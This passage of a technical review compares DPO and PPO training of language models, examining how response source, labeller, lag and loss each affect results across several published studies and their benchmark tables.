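The first bracket measures the effect of using new responses with DPO's loss, and the second measures the effect of changing the loss when the responses are new. Without the fourth cell, we can't tell whether new responses help a policy-gradient method as much as they help DPO.

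The DPO arm usually keeps its original human labels, so the first bracket also includes a change of labeller. Relabelling the stored pairs with the reward model would remove that change, but the two losses would still use different information from the same reward model. PPO uses the size of the scores, while DPO uses only which response scored higher, so rewards of 2 and 1.9 produce the same DPO label as rewards of 2 and −5.

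PPO on fixed responses is rare because a policy-gradient method needs responses from the policy it is training. Guo and colleagues point out that in RLHF the policy's parameters enter the objective through the sampling, whereas in DPO on stored pairs they enter only through the loss. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient that PPO estimates is the average of

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

over responses y that π itself writes. If another model μ wrote them, each term needs a weight of π(y | x) / μ(y | x). In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1 and 5. The few stored copies of C dominate the estimate, and 1,000 stored responses are worth only about 350 new ones. Long responses make this far worse. If each of 200 tokens has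 become 5 per cent more probable since the response was written, the weight is about 17,000.

PPO's clipping avoids such weights, but when the responses are fixed, no new batch resets the ratios, so clipping soon removes much of the training signal. PPO also needs the writer's token probabilities, which a public dataset may not include. A developer could drop the weights and raise the probability of stored responses with high rewards, but that is a different algorithm, and its results would be little evidence about PPO. The closest practical cases are the asynchronous runs described earlier, in which reinforcement learning still worked with responses 128 steps old but needed a lower learning rate.

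Together, five papers cover the other three cells. Ivison and colleagues compare PPO with DPO directly. So does *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu, Fu and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced BPO. Guo and colleagues compare online DPO with stored DPO and with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward model learns from a language model's verdicts. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) and *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compare different versions of DPO.

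| Comparison | Responses | Labeller | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: online DPO and stored DPO | Different | Language model; people | Same |
| Guo and colleagues: online DPO and RLAIF | Current policy in both | Live judge; reward model fitted to the judge's labels | Different |
| Guo and colleagues: the same, with RLAIF's reward model in both | Current policy in both | Same | Different |
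| Xu and colleagues: PPO and stored DPO | Different | Reward model; original labels | Different |
| Xu and colleagues: PPO and iterative DPO, dialogue | Current policy in both, with different lags | Reward model in both | Different |
| Ivison and colleagues: PPO and stored DPO | Different | Reward model; original labels | Different |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai: DPO with and without a preference model's labels | Same stored pairs | Different | Same form |
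| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott: online DPO and stored DPO | Current policy; starting model | Same reward model | Same |

Only the third, seventh and last rows change one thing at a time, and even the last has a complication.

### A better judge or newer responses

In a study by Guo and colleagues, human raters clearly preferred online DPO to DPO on stored human labels. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged its responses during training. Quality is the raters' average score out of 5.

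| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Stored wins | Quality, online and stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

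The advantage holds for three losses, so it isn't specific to DPO. Stored DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 updates, but Guo and colleagues chose the best version of each policy before the raters saw them, so stopping the stored run too late doesn't explain the advantage either. Online DPO wrote longer answers, which raters often favour, but it still scored higher at each length when they grouped the summaries by length.

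In every row, though, the labeller changes along with the responses. Guo and colleagues showed how much the labeller matters by training online DPO on Reddit summaries with three judges of different sizes. Gemini Pro, another Google model, compared the resulting policies with four others. The figures are online DPO's win rates.

| Live judge | Against the starting model | Against stored DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
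|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

All three runs used the same loss and responses generated by the current policy, so the rise from 35.8 to 82.1 per cent comes from the judge. With the small or medium judge, online DPO did worse than DPO on stored human labels, so new responses did not make up for weaker labels on this task.

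Two other results suggest the loss is less severe. Human raters gave the policy trained with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5, almost the same as stored DPO's 3.46, although Gemini Pro had preferred stored DPO by a wide margin. When Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S for helpfulness with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge, online DPO beat stored DPO 59.4 per cent of the time. How good a judge has to be seems to depend on the task. A cleaner test of the effect of the responses would be to train DPO on the stored pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels, the same labels used to train RLAIF's reward model.

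RLHF's reward model learned from the same stored human labels that stored DPO used. RLHF trained on the policy's own responses throughout, but it did no better than DPO trained on stored responses. Raters gave RLHF 3.38 and stored DPO 3.46. When they chose the best of four summaries, they picked online DPO 58 per cent of the time, stored DPO 7 per cent, RLHF 6 per cent and RLAIF 3 per cent, and the rest were ties.

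In online DPO, the judge compares the policy's new responses directly, whereas in RLAIF it compared stored responses, and a frozen reward model extrapolates from those comparisons to score new ones. Guo and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the two methods get feedback from identical models, so "only the learning procedures differ". The difference in feedback affected results in the run described earlier, where online DPO with RLAIF's reward model won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons with the version that used the judge directly.

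The same run is also the paper's best evidence about the loss. Online DPO still beat RLAIF when it used RLAIF's reward model. Both policies generated their own responses and the same model scored them, so the direct loss did better than reinforcement learning here. Guo and colleagues don't report the margin, and a better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have reversed the result.

### PPO and iterative DPO

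Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with PPO ahead on nearly every task. Their study is valuable because it includes iterative DPO, the bottom left cell of the design. Their version resets the reference model to the latest policy in each round.

The dialogue and safety results below are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model published with the safety dataset. For APPS, a set of programming problems, the figure is the share solved within five attempts. On CodeContests, a harder set, each model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten.

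| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | Stored DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | Not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
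| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, PPO leads stored DPO by 0.107. Iterative DPO closes 0.067 of that gap, or 63 per cent, while keeping the DPO loss. The loss therefore accounts for at most the remaining 0.040, which also includes any effects of differences in lag, reference and tuning. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, PPO beat stored DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and iterative DPO by 36 to 28, with 36 ties. The standard error on each lead is about 8 points, so PPO's 8-point lead over iterative DPO could easily be noise. Human judges also preferred PPO to iterative DPO, by 38 to 33.

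DPO produced safe responses 55.4 per cent of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset. Further fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset, which moved the model closer to the stored data, raised this to 71.8 per cent. One round of iterative DPO reached 86.7 per cent, and two rounds reached 99.7 per cent, which matches PPO. The response source, or the labeller that changed with it, can therefore account for all of DPO's safety deficit.

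Helpfulness is harder to interpret because the main comparison uses different data for each method. The DPO figures come from a dataset without the pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, while PPO's come from the full dataset. When Xu and colleagues removed the same pairs for PPO, in an appendix, its helpfulness fell from 1.69 to −8.04, far below DPO's −2.86, and its safe responses fell from 99.5 to 94.9 per cent, slightly below DPO's 95.8. They explain that the reward model then learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe. On the full dataset, PPO did far better than DPO from either starting model, so which method looks more helpful depends on which pairs the developer keeps.

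Another appendix tests how the choice of reference model affects a 13-billion-parameter model's results on APPS. With the original pretrained model as the reference, DPO solved 0.24 per cent of problems and PPO solved 13.8 per cent. With a fine-tuned model closer to the preference data, DPO solved 12.8 per cent and PPO solved 15.1 per cent. PPO's lead shrank from 13.6 points to 2.3, though neither loss changed. A change this large would be hard to explain if DPO's loss were the main problem.

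On programming problems, iterative DPO does worse than the fine-tuned model at every size tested. This seems to be better evidence for PPO, because both methods use test cases as a nearly perfect labeller, but they learn from different responses. For each APPS problem, the model wrote five programs, and when all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model fails all five attempts on 61 per cent of introductory test problems and 96 per cent of competition problems. If the training problems were as hard, most of the pairs compared someone else's program with the policy's own.

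Such pairs let DPO lower its loss by learning to tell the writers' styles apart. They were used because DPO needs a correct program and an incorrect one in each pair, and the policy could not write a correct one. PPO does not need pairs, but it learns little about a problem on which every attempt fails. For CodeContests, stored DPO trained only on programs from the dataset, and after one pass the policy wrote many meaningless fragments.

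PPO also got more care. Xu and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the programming problems and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. They trained DPO for one pass, because its performance got worse. They also found that PPO depends heavily on tuning:

| PPO version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 64 responses per batch | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
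| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a slowly moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

In programming, iterative DPO scores 34.2 per cent and baseline PPO 18.0, so a researcher who tested only the baseline would have concluded that iterative DPO is better. The dialogue result depends less on how PPO is tuned, since even the baseline scores higher than iterative DPO's 0.678. At 7 billion parameters, the fully tuned PPO did slightly worse than the fine-tuned model on all three levels of APPS.

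Xu and colleagues also argue against DPO on theoretical grounds. They prove that any policy PPO could reach with a reward model fitted to a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but that the reverse doesn't hold. Their counterexample has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a good answer and a bad one a probability of 0.5 each, and the third a probability of 0. The dataset has one comparison, in which the labeller prefers the good answer to the bad one. A policy that gives the good answer a probability of 0.1, the bad one 0 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the first two. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out.

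This is a weakness of DPO on stored pairs, but it depends on the responses as much as on the loss. If that policy wrote new responses, it would produce the third answer nine times out of ten, and a labeller could judge it. The proof therefore compares the same two diagonal cells as the experiments do. The counterexample also requires the reference to give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which a language model sampling from its full distribution doesn't do. With a tiny nonzero probability, PPO could also drift towards the third answer if its reward model overrated it.

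### Data quality and the choice of algorithm

Ivison and colleagues matched DPO and PPO more carefully than most. They started every run from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, used the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. The starting model scores 56.8.

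| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scores higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference is statistically significant in a paired test. Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead with Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1 (a parenthesis in their text reverses this).

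The choice of dataset made a much larger difference. Across 14 datasets used for DPO training, the average score ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. That 9.5-point spread is more than 13 times PPO's average lead. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the gap between the best and worst of many datasets against an average difference between two algorithms. The datasets also differ in their prompts and size, as well as in their responses and labels.

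In UltraFeedback, the labeller gave each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores, instead of by the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0. Changing how one dataset's labels were used therefore improved the result as much as switching to PPO did on average. Ivison and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the responses.

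Some of the differences behind the average are large, and they go in both directions. PPO leads by 2.9 points in programming and 1.3 in reasoning but trails by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score was 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores are within a point. Many of the preferred responses in Chatbot Arena may be unsafe, and DPO trains directly on their text, whereas PPO uses them only to learn a score. The safety lead may therefore come from which responses the policy trains on, but the experiment can't confirm this.

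The remaining difference, noted in a footnote in the paper, is that PPO also trained on responses that the policy generated, although PPO and DPO used the same number of labelled pairs. The 0.7-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of new responses, labels produced by a reward model during training, and a policy-gradient loss. There was no online DPO run to help separate these effects.

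Ivison and colleagues varied the labeller within PPO. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6. These effects look much smaller than the one Guo and colleagues found with a larger judge. The measures may explain part of the difference, because a model's comparison of summaries directly measures qualities that a policy can learn from a judge, while a multiple-choice test of knowledge does not. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model also compares answers, the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the broader data raised the win rate from 26.1 to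 31.6 per cent.

### How much an explicit preference model explains

Zhang, Zhou and Cai ask why iterative DPO usually beats stored DPO even when both begin with the same comparisons. They accept that new responses are probably part of the answer, but credit much of the lead to the explicit preference model. Iterative DPO uses this separate scoring model to label the new responses, while stored DPO has only its implicit reward.

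In one experiment, researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and trained smaller models on its labels. The explicit preference model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model. The explicit model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. One reason may be that the implicit reward is too flexible. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the implicit model could memorise them.

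They then built DP3O, which gives stored DPO the benefit of an explicit preference model without any new responses. It fits the preference model to the stored pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs with a mixture of the original labels and the model's estimated probabilities. Suppose the preference model gives response A a 0.73 chance of beating B, and the labeller chose A. Ordinary DPO treats A as certain to win and keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. With equal weight on the label and the estimate, DP3O's target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.87, and training stops widening the gap when the implicit rewards give A that probability of winning.

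The main results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Each win rate is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Responses | Win rate | Reward gain over the starting model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Stored | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
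| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | New in each round | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closes half of the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. Because the responses in the first two rows are identical, this is good evidence that better labels explain some of iterative DPO's lead. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given the remaining gap. That gap could come from new responses, from choosing the best and worst of eight candidates, or from training in rounds. Iterative DPO was behind stored DPO until its third round, with a win rate of 41.2 per cent after the first and 61.8 per cent after the second.

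An iterative method can work without an explicit preference model, since DICE made progress with only DPO's implicit reward and a length penalty. An explicit model also doesn't always help. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai reversed 30 per cent of the labels, DP3O had a win rate of 59.6 per cent and iterative DPO had 54.4. With 45 per cent reversed, iterative DPO fell to 11.3 per cent, while stored DPO had 37.6. Each round of iterative DPO had trained the policy on new responses labelled by a preference model that had learned very little.

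The researchers limit their theoretical claim to explicit and implicit models of the same size, and say that DP3O's benefit depends on how accurate the preference model is. The main experiments also give an advantage to a Bradley-Terry preference model, because the simulated labeller follows the Bradley-Terry equation exactly.

### When online DPO does worse

In CROCO, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained multilingual models on responses the models had generated themselves. For stored DPO, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM generated 64 responses to each prompt before training. A reward model scored them, and a program paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. For online DPO, the current policy generated 16 responses during training, and the same frozen reward model scored them. On seven Danish tests, stored DPO improved on the starting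 model by about 0.6 points after 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and was less stable.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott attribute the failure of online training to a feedback loop. As the online policy changes, it produces responses that the reward model overrates, and the next update makes them more common. Stored DPO avoids this loop because all its labels are on the starting model's responses, so changes in the policy don't affect which responses get labeled. The explanation is plausible, particularly because the reward model was trained on English comparisons and was scoring Danish. But PPO has the same loop and often works well, so the loop alone can't explain why online training failed here.

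The number of candidates is another possible explanation. The researchers had limited computing power, so they reduced the number from 64 in the stored version to 16 in the online version. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 responses is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is about 1.8 above it. The preferred responses used to train the stored version were therefore probably better, whichever policy wrote them.

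Danish may also be an unusual test case. Training EuroLLM on responses from a different, smaller model, using data from all seven languages, raised the Danish score by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for EuroLLM's own responses. In five of the other six languages, EuroLLM's own responses gave the better result. The paper calls its online result "suggestive", which seems right for a difference of about half a point in one language. A stronger test would give both versions 64 candidates and track the reward model's scores alongside independent judgments. If the feedback loop is the cause, the scores should keep rising after the judgments stop improving.

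## Experiments that vary where the responses come from

Comparisons of PPO with DPO usually change the responses, the labeller and the loss together. Fewer experiments keep the loss fixed and vary who wrote the responses, or how long before training they were written. Their results look contradictory at first. Some policies learn much more from their own new responses than from stored ones, some learn more from other models' text, and one 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on comparisons between two smaller models' answers.

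### One loss with stored and new responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the same direct loss, IPO, on stored responses and on the policy's own new ones. For a pair in which the labeller preferred A to B, IPO minimises

[ β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) − 1/2 ]².

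DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two implicit rewards, whereas IPO aims for a gap of exactly 1/2. With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B should grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and then stop. (The paper's main text prints the target differently. The version here, from its appendix, fits its statement that a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.)

People could not have judged every response in the experiment, so Tang and colleagues trained a large preference model on human comparisons and treated its labels as correct. They used this "golden" model to relabel all the stored pairs, then trained one policy directly on those pairs. For the other policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same relabelled pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses during training. To evaluate both policies, they used the golden model to compare each policy's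 responses with those of a fixed, strong policy.

| | Stored responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Whoever wrote the public dataset | Current policy, lag 0 |
| Labeller | Golden judge, 11 billion parameters | Learned preference model, 770 million parameters |
| Policy and loss | 770 million parameters, IPO | The same |
| Settings tried | Several learning rates, values of β and training lengths | One set |

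The two runs use different labellers, but the difference favours the run on stored responses, which learned from the golden judge's own verdicts. The other policy learned from an imperfect copy of those verdicts and was also tuned less. If it still does better, better labels are unlikely to be the reason.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which they treat as a budget, because comparing after equal numbers of updates could favour the policy that moves faster. On each of four datasets, both policies' win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew, because the policies eventually overfitted their training signal. The policy trained on new responses generally won more often at a given divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot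 Arena. KL divergence does not account for the compute used to write and label new responses, so the advantage might be smaller for a developer with a fixed amount of compute.

The starting model had already learned to imitate both responses in every stored pair, so the stored text was close to what the policy wrote at first. This removed most of the initial distribution shift. A developer who trains an unrelated model on a downloaded dataset would start with a larger shift than these runs had.

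### Replaying the same responses in another order

A policy that keeps generating responses is trained on more varied text than a fixed dataset contains, which might explain why it performs better. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from the run on new responses (4,000 updates of 32 pairs each), along with the preference model's labels. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the saved data.

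When the batches are replayed in their original order, the replay reproduces the first run almost exactly, because each batch trains a policy with the same parameters as the one that generated its responses. The lag between the two policies is effectively zero, even though every response and label exists before the replay begins. Losing even a batch or two to a hardware interruption made the two learning curves diverge.

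Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs. The prompts, responses, labels and loss stayed the same, but each batch now mixed text from every stage of the first run. Shuffling moved a response, on average, about 1,300 updates earlier or later in training. Except on Chatbot Arena, the shuffled replay did little better than training on the ordinary stored pairs.

Since the shuffled data contain everything the first policy saw, variety can't explain most of the lead. The labels can't explain most of it either. Zhang, Zhou and Cai, discussed in the previous section, credited part of iterative DPO's advantage to labels from an explicit preference model, but here the shuffled replay had such labels and gained little from them. Its responses no longer matched the policy learning from them.

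Shuffling also changes the order of response quality, since weak responses from the start of the first run can appear at the end of the replay. When Tang and colleagues gradually increased the amount of shuffling, performance stayed level at first and then dropped. Slightly old responses therefore did not hurt performance, as in the asynchronous runs with a lag of one update.

### Exceptions to the shuffling result

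On Chatbot Arena, the shuffled replay came close to the run on new responses. For this dataset, which responses the policy sees seems to matter more than when it sees them. The result has limited practical use because a developer can get the shuffled data only by first completing the run it is meant to replace.

The results also depend on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that trains the policy only to imitate the preferred response in each pair. New responses still beat the ordinary stored pairs on two of the three datasets, but the shuffled replay now did about as well as the original run. On Chatbot Arena, at higher divergences, imitating the stored preferred responses did slightly better than using new responses. Timing may matter more with IPO because IPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which is useful while the policy still generates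 them but probably does little good once it has stopped.

Larger policies depended less on the order of the data. As Tang and colleagues raised the policy's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between the shuffled replay and the original run narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between new responses and the ordinary stored pairs narrowed more slowly. On Chatbot Arena, new responses and stored pairs gave similar results at 3 billion parameters. Today's much larger models may not depend on data order to the same degree.

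The learned preference model agreed with the golden judge less often as the run continued and the policy moved away from the stored pairs. This probably contributed to the eventual fall in win rate, so fresh responses delayed the damage from fitting an imperfect target but did not prevent it.

A policy's ability to rank responses was also a poor guide to how well it wrote them. Tang and colleagues used each policy's implicit reward to predict which response in a stored pair the golden judge preferred. Policies trained on those pairs were right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Policies trained on new responses were right slightly less than 50 per cent of the time, yet they wrote better responses. A developer who monitors only accuracy on stored pairs could therefore choose the worse policy.

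### How often the policy needs to write

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how far the model writing the responses lagged behind the model being trained. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on responses from a second copy of the model, which received the latest parameters every s updates. They call training "online" when s is 1, "semi-online" when s is larger, and "offline" when the starting model writes all the responses. Within each task, they used the same labeller for every schedule.

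For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The other task used ordinary chatbot requests, and a frozen reward model chose the best and worst responses. The first two result columns give the percentage of problems solved. Arena-Hard is a test similar to AlpacaEval 2, judged here by GPT-4o.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
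|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | Not run | Not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update, although the average lag was about 50 updates. On open-ended requests, intervals of 5 and 10 updates recovered most of the gain, but training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use with that task's settings. The tolerable lag therefore seems to depend on the task and the training settings, so a developer can't assume that an interval that worked in one run will work in another.

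These runs also fill three cells of the previous section's two-by-two design, all with the same labeller. On Math500, GRPO scores 4.4 points higher than DPO trained on stored responses. Switching DPO to new responses adds 5.0 points, and then switching the loss to GRPO subtracts 0.6. The same two changes give +29.9 and −7.9 on AlpacaEval 2, and +12.2 and +3.9 on Arena-Hard. On all three benchmarks, changing the responses has a much larger effect than changing the loss.

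The gap on open-ended tasks may overstate the value of fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts, and a full run of 1,500 updates went through them about 47 times. If the stored run had one pair per prompt, it repeated the same 1,000 pairs, while the other runs trained on new pairs on each pass. Generating many more responses before training might have narrowed the gap.

The reference policy is another possible confound. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some DPO runs and updated it along with the writing copy in others. In mathematics, responses in online DPO could shrink until performance collapsed if the reference stayed fixed. In runs that updated the reference, the benefit of new responses includes the benefit of resetting it, which was considerable in the BPO experiments described earlier. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran GRPO only with the writing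 copy refreshed at every training update, so their results don't show how well it works with older responses.

Generating new responses during training did not protect abilities that the labeller did not assess. Online DPO on chatbot requests lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chatbot requests and maths problems together raised the score to 57.3 and still improved performance on chatbot requests.

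A less controlled comparison also suggests that generating new responses only occasionally is enough for problems with checkable answers. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in six rounds, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It averaged 48.2 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 48.8 and 47.7 for two models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. Training needed only one 80-gigabyte GPU. Because the models came from separate projects, small differences between their scores are weak evidence about the methods.

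### Where the high-reward responses lie

A policy can learn from its own responses only if some of them are good, so Tajwar and colleagues varied how likely the best responses were under the reference policy. Online DPO both trains on new responses and lowers the probability of bad ones, and they also separated these two features. They call the second a "negative gradient". DPO on stored pairs has a negative gradient, but imitating only the preferred responses does not.

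Tajwar and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they rewarded language models for the length of their answers. In one task, the shortest answer was best, but the reference policy rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best answer had the dataset's average length, which the reference policy often produced already. A third task again rewarded short answers, but they shortened most of the stored responses, so the stored data differed greatly from what the reference policy wrote.

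| Task | Where the highest reward lies | Fresher responses | Pushing down bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer | In responses the reference policy rarely writes | Help | Helps |
| Average length | In responses it often writes | Little difference | Little difference |
| Shortest answer, shortened data | In responses it rarely writes, though the data include them | Help | Helps |

Tajwar and colleagues varied the age of the responses in PPO by sampling 64, 128, 192 or 256 at a time and using 64 in each update, so no response was more than three updates old. Even so, the larger batches slowed learning when the best answers were rare. On the average-length task, batch size made almost no difference.

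This result is stricter than that of Tang and colleagues' experiment, where mild shuffling did little harm, but the two studies measure different things. A slower start may still lead to a similar final policy, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would hide the delay. How the policy reuses responses also matters. PPO could take eight passes over each batch with little loss, probably because clipping limits the influence of old responses. When the policy repeatedly imitated the best responses, a second pass helped but many more did harm.

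Sampling new responses and using a negative gradient worked best together on both shortest-answer tasks, where DPO on new responses learned faster and reached a better result than DPO on stored pairs, PPO, or imitation of good new responses. When the target was the average length, all the methods reached about the same result. Sampling provides examples of what the policy currently writes, and the negative gradient then quickly moves probability between the good and bad ones.

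Tajwar and colleagues also tested ordinary preference data, where it is harder to know where the best responses lie. Fresher responses improved two reinforcement learning methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In separate runs on stored pairs, DPO improved models more than imitating the preferred responses did, including a 7-billion-parameter model. These results fit the length experiments, but they don't confirm the explanation in the same way because no one controlled how common good responses were.

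Length is also an unusually easy target, because a program can measure it exactly and a reward model can learn it from few comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues did not vary the quality of the reward model. If the reward model doesn't score an unusual good response highly, it won't help for the policy to generate one. They therefore recommend preference data that cover more than the reference policy's usual output, even when the policy will later write its own responses.

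### When a policy's own responses are the worse choice

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares training a policy on its own responses with training it on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a range of other models. The same preference model, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters), labelled both sets of responses. The researchers trained each model with DPO for two rounds, using every combination of the two sources, and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

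| Training | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from stored responses as from its own. After a first round on stored responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from another round on stored ones. Phi-2 improved little with either source. A win rate near 5 per cent on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of almost 0.8 points, so the Phi-2 differences are weak evidence.

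The paper says the policy's own, "on-policy" responses are generated during the training loop, but its account of the experiments indicates that each model wrote two responses to every prompt once per round, before the updates began. With 61,135 pairs and 128 in each update, the lag would rise from zero to almost 480 updates. The first round therefore compares responses from the reference policy with responses from other policies, and almost all the responses in both groups are off-policy. The results show that a model's own responses can be the worse choice when it writes them in advance, but not that stored responses would beat a fresh batch generated at every update.

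The paper explains the reversal with two stages of alignment. In the first, "preference injection", the policy has learned little about what the labeller likes and its own responses rarely include good examples, so it benefits from varied text by other models. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it can already write good responses and benefits more from comparisons between them.

To identify the stage, the researchers use PairRM to compare the policy's responses with the stored ones, and they recommend using the policy's responses if those win more than half the time. Before the first round, the policy's responses won 62 per cent of comparisons for Llama 3, 40 per cent for Zephyr and 23 per cent for Phi-2. After Zephyr had trained on stored responses, its rate rose to 66 per cent. The formula printed for this score gives the stored responses' win rate instead, which contradicts both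 the algorithm and the results. The test takes little compute because it needs responses to only 2,000 prompts.

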